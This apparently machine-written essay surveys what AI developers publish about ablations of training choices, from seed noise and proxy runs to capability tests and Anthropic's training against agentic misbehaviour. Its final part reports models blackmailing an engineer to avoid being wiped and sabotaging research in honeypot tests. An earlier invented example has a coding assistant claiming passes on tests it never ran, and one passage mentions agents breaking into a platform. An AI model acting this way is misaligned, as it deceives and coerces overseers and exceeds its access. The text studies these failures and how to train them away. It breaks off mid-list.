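# What frontier AI developers publish about ablations of their own training choices

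## What an ablation is and what it takes to publish one

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence research, borrowed the word from biology in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. Engineers in that field knew why they had built each component but not how much it added to the whole system. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, the components of interest are the data, methods and settings used to train it. Researchers train one model with a component and one without it, keep everything else as equal as they can, and compare the results.

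Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do this routinely. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes data teams that train small models to choose between candidate datasets for a larger one. Companies publish only some of the results, since a good training recipe is a commercial asset, and outsiders who ask why a model behaves as it does depend heavily on those published results.

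### The stages of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of the process, documenting all of it for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and other text. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens then extends the length of text the model can handle at once.

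Post-training then shapes this base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), a grader (a program or another model) scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same six stages for another fully open model, meaning one released with its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

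Commercial developers can be much briefer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 with a system card, a document on the model's safety tests and risks. The card's training section describes post-training in one sentence, as a rigorous process aimed at producing an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in the company's constitution for Claude.

Each stage involves dozens of decisions. Some concern data, such as how strictly to filter out poor text or how much code to mix with prose. Others concern the objective, which in reinforcement learning is what the grader rewards. Developers also choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Later stages build on earlier ones, so a developer who changes something in pretraining has to repeat every later stage to see the effect on the finished model.

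### The effect of a component

Let $Y(R,s)$ be some measured outcome, say the share of test questions a model gets right, after training with recipe $R$ and random seed $s$. Let $R_{-c}$ be the same recipe without component $c$. The effect of the component is the difference in expected outcome:

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_s[Y(R,s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[Y(R_{-c},s)]$$

"Without" often means "with the older default in its place", since a model cannot train with no learning rate or no data at all.

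The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training data, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models. The expectation is an average over all possible seeds, which nobody can compute, so a developer estimates it from $n$ runs of each recipe. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated effect has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

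That error can be large. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 datasets, and for some datasets the standard deviation between runs reached 2 percentage points of accuracy. At that level, the standard error of the difference between two recipes is 2.8 points with one run each and 1.6 with three. Training the same recipe twice would produce gaps of about two points, so a two-point win between single runs is weak evidence that one recipe is better. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its experimenters had been ranking recipes on the untested assumption that a second run of the same recipe would return the same score. When they varied only the seed, the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that published error bars usually reflect.

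Testing adds noise of its own. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each on the same mathematics tests, and scores varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. One of those tests has only 30 questions, so one answer changes the score by about three points. A developer can reduce this noise by rerunning the test, but reducing noise from training requires another training run. For that reason, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its configurations and three seeds only for the one most important to its conclusions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats repeated seeds as requiring too much compute at large scale and instead uses the variation between the last few checkpoints of one run. This is practical, but it measures only variation within a run, so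 it can miss the effect of an unlucky start when the run is otherwise steady.

### Confounds and interactions

A confound is a second difference that accompanies the one under study. Two companies' released models differ in data, optimiser and design, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of either company's data. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company trained its SmolLM3 model, gives the standard remedy of changing one thing at a time.

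It is hard to change only one thing about a model at a time. Hugging Face tested whether a small model should use one shared table for reading words in and writing them out, or two separate tables. Separate tables raised the parameter count from 1.2 to 1.46 billion. To match sizes, the team also trained a version with separate tables and 12 layers instead of 16. It did worse than both of the others, but it also differed in depth. Some other difference always remains, and a good report states what it is.

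Even the settings that stay the same can decide the result. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version produced the better model at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. Using the same learning rate for both datasets favours whichever one suits that rate, whereas a production team would tune the rate to the data.

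Components also interact, meaning that the value of one depends on whether another is present. For components $a$ and $b$, writing $Y$ for the average over seeds, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = [Y(R)-Y(R_{-a})]-[Y(R_{-b})-Y(R_{-a,-b})]$$

which is zero when $a$ is worth the same with or without $b$. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study from Meta and several universities, give a striking case. A fix to numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on their baseline model's pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, far outside the margin of 0.02 that they measured from three repeated runs of their final recipe. They then built that recipe out of all their best choices and took the fix away again. In a model of 8 billion parameters it made little difference. In a larger model it helped. "How much does the fix contribute?" has no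 single answer.

### The price of asking

If a recipe has ten components, removing them one at a time takes ten runs on top of the full recipe. Testing every subset of the components takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ runs.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour (one chip for one hour). Ten extra runs would cost $27.5 million and occupy the same cluster for a year and a half. Running all 1,024 combinations would cost $2.8 billion and take 157 years. Using three seeds for each would triple the cost and time.

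Components that come late in training take less compute to test. An ablation of the reinforcement learning stage can start from a saved checkpoint and skip the earlier stages, and only about 9 of those 56 days went on post-training. Teams run many such tests. For Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project at the same institute, Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* reports about 1,000 evaluated checkpoints. Hundreds of them came from experimental runs, most on a model small enough to finish in under a day.

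A statistical design can also reduce the number of combinations to test. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a very small model using a balanced half of the 32 combinations, each run with two seeds. One change, a gate on the model's attention layers, cut the error measure by 0.019 when added alone to the plain model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it raised the error by 0.0018, which is within the noise. Because only half the combinations were run, the measured effect of the gate also contains any joint effect of the other four changes. This is called aliasing, and repeating the runs cannot separate the two effects. Removing one component at a time still hides more than the half-design does. It cannot reveal that two components help only in combination, as *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026)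 notes of a similar design for AI agents.

### Proxy runs

The main way to save compute is the proxy run, a smaller or shorter training run that stands in for the full one. Hugging Face used both kinds for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. Some ablations trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens, and others trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion. A run of the smaller model took a day and a half on eight GPUs, roughly a thousandth of the main run's GPU-hours. Even so, more than 100 ablations used 115,200 GPU-hours in total, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

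Ablations on small models sometimes give the wrong answer. Magnusson and colleagues used models of 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would be better at a billion, and they were right for about 80% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The larger models were less than seven times the size of the smaller ones. The gap can be much wider in practice: Moonshot AI used a model of 3 billion parameters for some of the ablations behind Kimi K2, which has a trillion. A company that picks a dataset this way and trains only one large model rarely learns of its mistakes, because it never trains a large model on the rejected dataset. Better technique helps. When Wang and colleagues trained their small models at a very low learning rate, the resulting ranking of 23 datasets agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation above 0.95) with the ranking from tuned models of a billion parameters.

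Training length can mislead as well. Khatri and colleagues found reinforcement learning methods that led at small budgets and fell behind at large ones. Their answer was to fit a curve to the early part of each run,

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness and $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half its gain. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run predicted the next 50,000 closely. This is good evidence that short runs can guide long ones, at least for stable recipes and for problems drawn from the same pool as the training set. It also undercuts a rule of thumb from Hugging Face, that whatever hurts at small scale is safe to discard. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, larger batches looked worse early on and finished higher.

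For safety questions, the most important limitation of a proxy is that it may not show the behaviour at all. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models can score no better than chance on some tasks, which leaves nothing to compare. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, developed fixes for deception, flattery and eight other failures in training runs of about 30 minutes on small models. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model might well go through. They also expect that harder failures may appear only in agents that work for days.

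### One misbehaviour, several suspects

Observing a fault in a model is not enough to identify its cause. In an invented example, a company releases a coding assistant, and users find that in 12% of sessions it reports passing tests that it never ran. Any of three causes could explain this. Pretraining may have included many forum posts in which people claim success without proof, the SFT examples may have come from an older model with the same habit, or the RL grader may have read only the assistant's closing message and rewarded it for sounding confident. Saved checkpoints show that the rate was 2% before RL and 12% after. This suggests that the grader is the cause, but RL could equally have amplified a habit learned from the SFT examples.

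So the company retrains from the base model, varying the examples and the grader:

| | Original grader | Grader that checks the test logs |
|---|---|---|
| Original SFT examples | 12% | 2% |
| Filtered SFT examples | 3% | 1% |

Changing the grader removes ten points, and filtering the examples removes nine. Together these exceed the size of the whole problem, because most of it needed both causes at once. If the company had run only one of these experiments, it could have truthfully blamed whichever cause it tested. The company has not tested the effect of the forum posts, because that would require pretraining the model again.

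### Questions to put to a disclosure

A published ablation is worth about as much as its answers to these questions.

1. What did the developer change? A single component supports a claim about that component. A bundle of changes supports a claim about the bundle.
2. From what starting model? The same training data can have one effect on a raw base model and another on a finished assistant.
3. How close was the test model to the production model, the one the company released? Chen and colleagues worked both with open models of a few billion parameters and with an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, and the second is much better evidence about Claude.
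4. How many runs did the developer make? When the same researchers removed parts of their own research set-up one at a time, they ran each condition once and called the result suggestive, which is the right word for it.
5. What was the result, and with what uncertainty? A reader needs the scores of both models and the spread between runs, and also some idea of how many other comparisons the company ran and left out.
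6. What materials did the developer release? Olmo 3 came with its data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so anyone with enough GPUs can rerun a comparison. A bar chart in a system card leaves the reader to take the company's word.

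## Ablations of capability in technical reports

OpenAI used to publish ablations of its assistants fairly freely. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which they trained at three sizes from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one version with supervised fine-tuning alone, one with reinforcement learning added, and one that also trained on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the largest model with all three kinds of training to the original GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time.

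The comparisons between versions were more informative because they showed which part of training caused the side effect and which part reduced it. Reinforcement learning by itself made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text back in reversed much of the decline, and it worked better than the obvious alternative, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

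OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did compare the model before and after post-training, which is a rough ablation of post-training as a whole. The model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training and 74.0% after it. The base model's confidence closely matched its chance of being right, but post-training made the match considerably worse.

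Since then, many of the most detailed ablations have come from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and lately from Microsoft.

### Architecture

These companies' largest models are mixtures of experts. Some layers in these models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

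DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) tests two parts of that design. One is multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module learns to predict the token after the next one. DeepSeek can discard the module after training, so the finished model takes no more computation to run. The company trained models with and without the module at two sizes, the larger with 229 billion parameters (21 billion active) on 540 billion tokens. At the larger size, adding the module raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 44.5% to 53.7%, and on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 72.3% to 74.0%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%.

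DeepSeek gives one score per model and no measure of spread. The gain on HumanEval comes to 15 problems, and the gain on GSM8K, on its own, would be hard to tell from seed noise. Scores rose on most of the benchmarks in both pairs, which is better evidence. The size of the models in the larger pair makes the test look a little closer to full scale than it was. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token, and by that rule each model in the larger pair took about 2% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

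The second test concerns the router, which tends to overuse a few experts. The usual remedy adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. DeepSeek instead adjusts the router directly, and its larger test model scored 74.5% on GSM8K with this adjustment and 70.7% with the penalty. DeepSeek then investigated the reason for the difference, which few reports do. The penalty had applied within each piece of text, whereas the adjustment balanced use across a whole batch. When DeepSeek applied the penalty across the batch instead, a model of 1 billion parameters reached the same held-out loss (the error in predicting unseen text) as with the adjustment, 2.253, compared with 2.258 under the original penalty.

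Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, also concludes that the scope of the balancing matters much more than the type of penalty. It warns that giving experts a fixed capacity and dropping the tokens that do not fit can change the results of comparisons between balancing methods, even when few tokens are dropped.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. The report on it is unusually explicit about method. For each proposed change, Microsoft AI trains a "ladder" of models of increasing size, holding the number of tokens per active parameter constant. It fits a curve to the losses of the baseline design,

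$$L = f(C) = AC^{-\alpha} + E$$

where $C$ is the training cost, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ describe how the rest shrinks as cost rises. If a candidate design reaches loss $L'$ at cost $C'$, its efficiency gain is

$$\text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

The gain is the compute the baseline would need to match the candidate, divided by the compute the candidate used. A gain of 1.3 means that the baseline needs 30% more compute. Microsoft AI says that the benefit of a new idea often fades as the compute budget grows. Measuring the gain at several budgets shows whether this is happening.

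Measuring efficiency by training time instead of operations can reverse the result of an ablation. MAI-Thinking-1 alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, while the more common design puts experts in every layer. On models with 0.4 to 2.6 billion active parameters, a version of the common design with one shared expert had an efficiency gain of 1.03 when Microsoft AI counted operations and 0.82 when it counted training time. The company based its decision on training time and kept the alternating layers. A competitor with faster code for the common design could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment.

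That 3% gain has no error bar. Microsoft AI made its training software deterministic, which slowed it somewhat, so two runs with the same settings on the same hardware produce bit-for-bit identical models. This is very useful for tracing faults, but it can't replace running several seeds, because it only reproduces the result of one seed.

Developers do not always choose the option that performs best in an ablation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that, with eight experts active per token, a model choosing among 384 experts needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given loss than one choosing among 64, and Moonshot adopted 384. Microsoft AI measured gains over 256 experts of 1.19 for 512 and 1.35 for 1,024, but chose 512 to keep training and use efficient. Moonshot made a similar trade-off with attention heads, the units that relate each token to earlier ones. Doubling their number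 improved the loss by 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the compute needed to run the model on very long inputs by 83%, so the company kept the smaller number.

Some published gains come from several changes made together, so they are not ablations. For example, Microsoft AI charts the efficiency of successive generations of its design, with a gain of 1.69 from the second generation to the fourth. Each generation made several changes, including some that the chart leaves out.

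### Pretraining data

The value of a data source depends on what else is in the mixture and on how often the model sees it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing midtraining data by training a small model on an equal mix of the previous mixture and the new source. Microsoft AI also raises a source to 50% to isolate its effect. This makes the effect easy to see, but the share is unrealistically high, since all the mathematics in the final mixture for MAI-Thinking-1 comes to 5.4%. The company therefore also tests the source on the ladder at its planned share, with all the other sources included.

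Moonshot used an early checkpoint of Kimi K2 to test whether a model learns more from training on the same text repeatedly or on paraphrases of it. The measure was SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8%, ten passes over a single machine-written paraphrase gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten paraphrases gave 28.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first paraphrase. The finding is useful to other developers and does not reveal which sources Moonshot bought or collected.

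Microsoft AI reports a data ablation in which a result from small models did not hold at larger scale. For an earlier generation of its models, the company had two candidate data mixtures. One was about half code, and the other gave much more weight to science and mathematics. Small models trained on the science-heavy mixture were better at predicting held-out science text. Microsoft AI then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens, changing only the weights of the sources. The science-heavy model was better at science early on, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead.

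By the same rule of thumb as before, each of these runs used more than 40% of the compute of MAI-Thinking-1's main pretraining run. Companies rarely train the rejected option at such a scale, so even a single pair of runs is valuable evidence. With only one run per mixture, the final gap could be partly due to chance, but a steady crossing over trillions of tokens is harder to attribute to chance than a difference between two final scores.

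Microsoft AI traced the likely cause to two sources of good science text that contained many near-duplicates. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. The company hypothesizes that small models gained a great deal from these sources, while a large model had little left to learn from them. This is plausible, but the mixtures also differed in other ways. A third large run, on the science-heavy mixture without the two sources, would test the hypothesis directly.

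Because of this episode, the company changed its procedure. To choose the final mixture, it sampled candidates and trained several thousand models of 0.76 to 4 billion active parameters, varying the weights within each category of data and then between categories. It retrained the finalists with 2.8 times more compute, and this time the best candidate still ranked first. The final mixture was 54.6% code.

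### Rewards or a teacher

The best-documented comparison in post-training is between learning from rewards and learning from a teacher model's outputs. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has evidence on both. The company first applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3's base model, without supervised fine-tuning, rewarding correct answers and a fixed format. According to the version of the paper in *Nature*, the model's score on AIME 2024, a 30-question mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. So a large model can acquire this skill without examples of reasoning to imitate in post-training.

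DeepSeek then tried the same on a smaller base model, Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, which scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on examples written by the finished DeepSeek-R1, it scored 72.6%. For a developer who already has DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuning on its examples is clearly the better choice. But as a test of two ways to create an ability, the comparison unfairly favors fine-tuning, because it leaves out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times larger than the Qwen model and went through its own reinforcement learning.

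Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison, starting two training methods from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. That checkpoint had already learned from a teacher's written answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. The other method, in which the model wrote its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gave to each token, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. These figures again leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Even so, reaching a higher score from the same starting point with about a tenth of the GPU-hours is strong evidence that a company with a good large model should not train its small ones by reinforcement learning alone.

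Score gains of this kind can come with longer answers. When DeepSeek added reasoning examples from an R1 model to the supervised fine-tuning data of the older DeepSeek-V2.5, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average answer grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. Part of the gain may come simply from the model writing more before it gives its final answer.

Microsoft AI refuses to train its models to imitate other companies' models. It argues for this as a design principle, saying that imitation produces intelligence faster but without the "steerability and robustness" that long training needs. The results from DeepSeek and Alibaba do not refute this, because the two companies measured test scores but not steerability.

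Later training can also weaken capabilities gained earlier, as InstructGPT had shown. Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME 2024 over the two stages that followed reinforcement learning on reasoning, and the company accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Microsoft AI found that reasoning declined slowly during its last stage, which targets safety and style, unless it kept some science and coding problems in the training set.

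The Microsoft report contains many findings on reinforcement learning but few numbers. It describes extensive ablations of retraining an earlier checkpoint on reasoning that the model produced during reinforcement learning. About a million samples were enough to match the teacher. Including samples with wrong final answers worked about as well as keeping only those with correct ones. Samples from several late checkpoints gave a better start to further training than samples from the last checkpoint alone. The report gives no scores for these results, so other developers can learn what to try first but not how much improvement to expect.

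Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining proceeds. Microsoft AI lowered it to a tenth of its peak, rather than the hundredth it considers more common, because the smaller reduction gave better results after reinforcement learning. Almost no small experiment could detect this effect of a pretraining choice on a later stage, and comparing only base models could have led to a different choice.

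The reports cover the reward itself the least. Both DeepSeek and Microsoft AI added a reward term that favours a single language in the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. In DeepSeek's ablation, the term slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people find the result easier to read. Microsoft AI added the term because reasoning in mixed languages came with unstable training, and found that changing how the model samples words prevented stray foreign words about as well. It also reports, again without figures, that graders scoring style on a three-grade scale worked better than those with finer scales, because they were harder for the model to exploit.

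### The closed models

The documents that accompany the leading closed models mostly compare finished products. For example, the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Astra, compares the model with an earlier release, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to difficult requests without refusing more harmless ones. This comparison gives customers some help in choosing between the two models, but researchers can learn very little from it about why the results differ, because a comparison of two releases has many confounds.

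Within a week, OpenAI amended the card to identify which of its alignment tests it built after training. The amendment also explains how one test, a honeypot that gives the model a staged chance to misbehave, relates to training and to the incident at Hugging Face that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into the platform. A good score means less if the model trained on something similar to the test, and the amendment helps readers judge whether it did. Unlike an ablation, it does not identify which part of training produced the score.

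OpenAI also describes the types and quantities of GPT-6 Astra's training data in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it prepared for the European Union. Learning what any of that data contributed would still require a model trained without it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Because the two configurations share the same training, comparing them would show the effect of the safeguards but not the effect of a training choice.

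Google has published more documents over time, but they have not become much more detailed about training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers its advances in architecture and training only briefly. Google DeepMind intended its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) to give more information than before about training data and intended uses. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9. Later that month, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) introduced a newer model as the company's strongest. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November 2026, lists a card for Argon but none for Carbon.

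xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sets itself the task of measuring safety-relevant behaviour: malicious use, loss of control and capabilities with dangerous applications. That is a reasonable job for a system card. It is also a different job from explaining how the behaviour arose, and a company can do the first thoroughly without attempting the second.

### The record by developer

The table collects the capability ablations described above. An empty cell means that none of them falls there.

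| Developer and report | Architecture | Pretraining data | Post-training | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | | | SFT, reinforcement learning, added pretraining text | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | | | All of post-training, before and after | The production model |
| DeepSeek, V3 | Multi-token prediction, expert balancing | | Reasoning examples from a teacher | Architecture: up to 229 billion parameters, trained briefly. Post-training: an older production model |
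| DeepSeek, R1 | | | Rewards against a teacher, single-language reward | Rewards against a teacher: 32 billion |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | Number of experts and attention heads | Repeated against paraphrased text | | Architecture: smaller models. Data: an early checkpoint of the production model |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | | | Rewards against a teacher, later stages | 8 and 32 billion |
| Microsoft AI, MAI-Thinking-1 | Expert layout, number of experts | Code-heavy against science-heavy mixture, mixture search | Reasoning samples and graders, without scores | Layout: up to 2.6 billion active. Mixtures: up to 23 billion active |

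Companies publish ablations of more than architecture. Post-training has the most entries in the table, but nearly all of them compare broad methods, such as training with rewards versus learning from a teacher model. Few test what the reward favours. DeepSeek plots benchmark results with and without its single-language reward, while Microsoft AI gives no scores for its style graders. The data ablations cover techniques or anonymous blends, and Microsoft AI does not name the two sources that gave misleading results in its small models. Readers can inspect the training text only in fully open projects such as Olmo 3.

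Developers have the least to lose by being open about architecture. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2 can count its experts, so Moonshot gives away little by explaining why it chose that number. The weights do not reveal the data mixture as readily, and publishing a list of sources can lead to lawsuits and help competitors copy it. Microsoft AI cites privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons for not listing its datasets and suppliers. Meta's ablations of a disputed data source became public only through a court case.

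Architecture is also easier to test than datasets or rewards. Developers can train two small models with different designs on the same text and rank them by loss within days. To compare datasets, they must choose which held-out text to measure loss on, and the ranking may change with scale. To compare rewards, they need a model that is already capable, a long run of reinforcement learning and a measure of success other than the reward itself. Outsiders would also find the result hard to use, since each company has its own graders.

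### Why the outcome is seldom safety

Microsoft AI chose its pretraining data by minimising one number. It is a weighted average of how badly the model predicts held-out text in five categories:

$$0.5\,\text{code} + 0.175\,\text{STEM} + 0.175\,\text{maths} + 0.1\,\text{general knowledge} + 0.05\,\text{multilingual}$$

No term in this number measures safety, so if two mixtures had produced assistants that were equally good at code but one assistant was more deceptive, the number would not have reflected the difference.

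Microsoft AI compares candidate mixtures by held-out loss for practical reasons. A base model only continues text, so most questions about an assistant's conduct can't be answered until post-training is over, and the company considers a full post-training run for every candidate mixture prohibitively expensive. Held-out loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly even in small models. The search over thousands of mixtures would have been impossible without such a measure. As a result, developers settle most pretraining choices before anyone can observe the behaviour that a safety researcher cares about.

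Safety is also harder to score than a contest problem, which has a correct answer, because whether a reply is safe depends on the company's policy and on how a judge reads it. When Microsoft AI was designing the reward for its safety training, it audited sampled responses and found that 87.8% of those that broke its policy still received at least 3 out of 5 from the model it had trained to predict human preferences. A simple weighted average could therefore have rewarded well-written violations, so the company gives the minimum reward to any response that a safety judge marks as a violation, however good it is otherwise.

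The audit is good evidence that the plain average was a bad reward, but it does not measure how much safer the gate made the finished model. Measuring that would require training a second model with the plain average and running the same safety tests on both.

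## Safety experiments that change the training data or the reward

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional office scenarios. In one, an AI agent reading a company's emails learned that an engineer was about to wipe the agent and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail the engineer, and Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's account of how it removed this behaviour through training includes one of the most detailed sets of safety ablations from any frontier developer.

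*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible explanations for the model's misbehaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training on other skills, such as coding, might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. They conclude that the gap is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety data was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools such as email. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, combines the first two explanations and reaches the same conclusion.

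Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Anthropic pretrained both models before it published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

### Right answers and the reasons for them

The team first tried training on scenarios very similar to those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of honeypots in which an unethical act would serve the assistant's goal. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

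For the next version, the team generated the responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) urging the assistant to be open, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted this paragraph before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to reason about its ethical obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%.

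In the last dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution. The dataset contained no honeypots, but its 3 million tokens did as well as 85 million tokens of the best honeypots.

| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
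| Honeypots, assistant resists and reasons about ethics | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | | 19% |

The bottom row comes from a strict ablation. Claude wrote the advice data in six steps. In the last, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response. Leaving out that step raised the rate to 19%, close to the 22% of a model with no extra training. So nearly all the benefit came from the quality of the answers rather than from training on conversations about dilemmas. Leaving out an earlier step, which polishes the users' questions, raised the rate to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

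Kutasov and colleagues take these results to mean that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but their comparisons change more than the reasons, since a rewritten response may also give different advice in a different tone. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation and delete its justification. The team did rule out the number of examples as an explanation, because results were similar when they cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

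The advice-trained model had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on honeypots did not help. A company that trains on scenarios like its test can therefore lower the measured rate without making the model much safer elsewhere, and it can no longer rely on the test as a warning.

### Documents and stories

The second group of experiments tried to change the model's expectations before it was trained as an assistant. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), developers train a model on machine-written text that resembles pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and fiction. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on such documents, then fine-tuned it on a small set of ordinary chats so that it could hold a conversation. The control model received only the chat fine-tuning.

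Training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour significantly, though none of the stories targeted blackmail. A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because they measure only blackmail and start from a model with far less safety training.

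One batch of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in hard conversations. Adding it to the other documents lowered misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter, and that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well. A control set of equally long stories about kind people, with no AI in them, would help show whether the AI characters matter.

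A simpler experiment changed only the prompt, giving the AI a name other than Claude in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under the other name. This supports the idea that safety training had linked good conduct to a character called Claude and left other AI characters closer to how they were after pretraining.

### Carrying the changes through reinforcement learning

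A fix applied early in training is of little use if later stages undo it. The team therefore prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model:

1. one with generic fine-tuning, mostly on tasks such as mathematics and coding;
2. one with the constitution documents, then the same generic fine-tuning;
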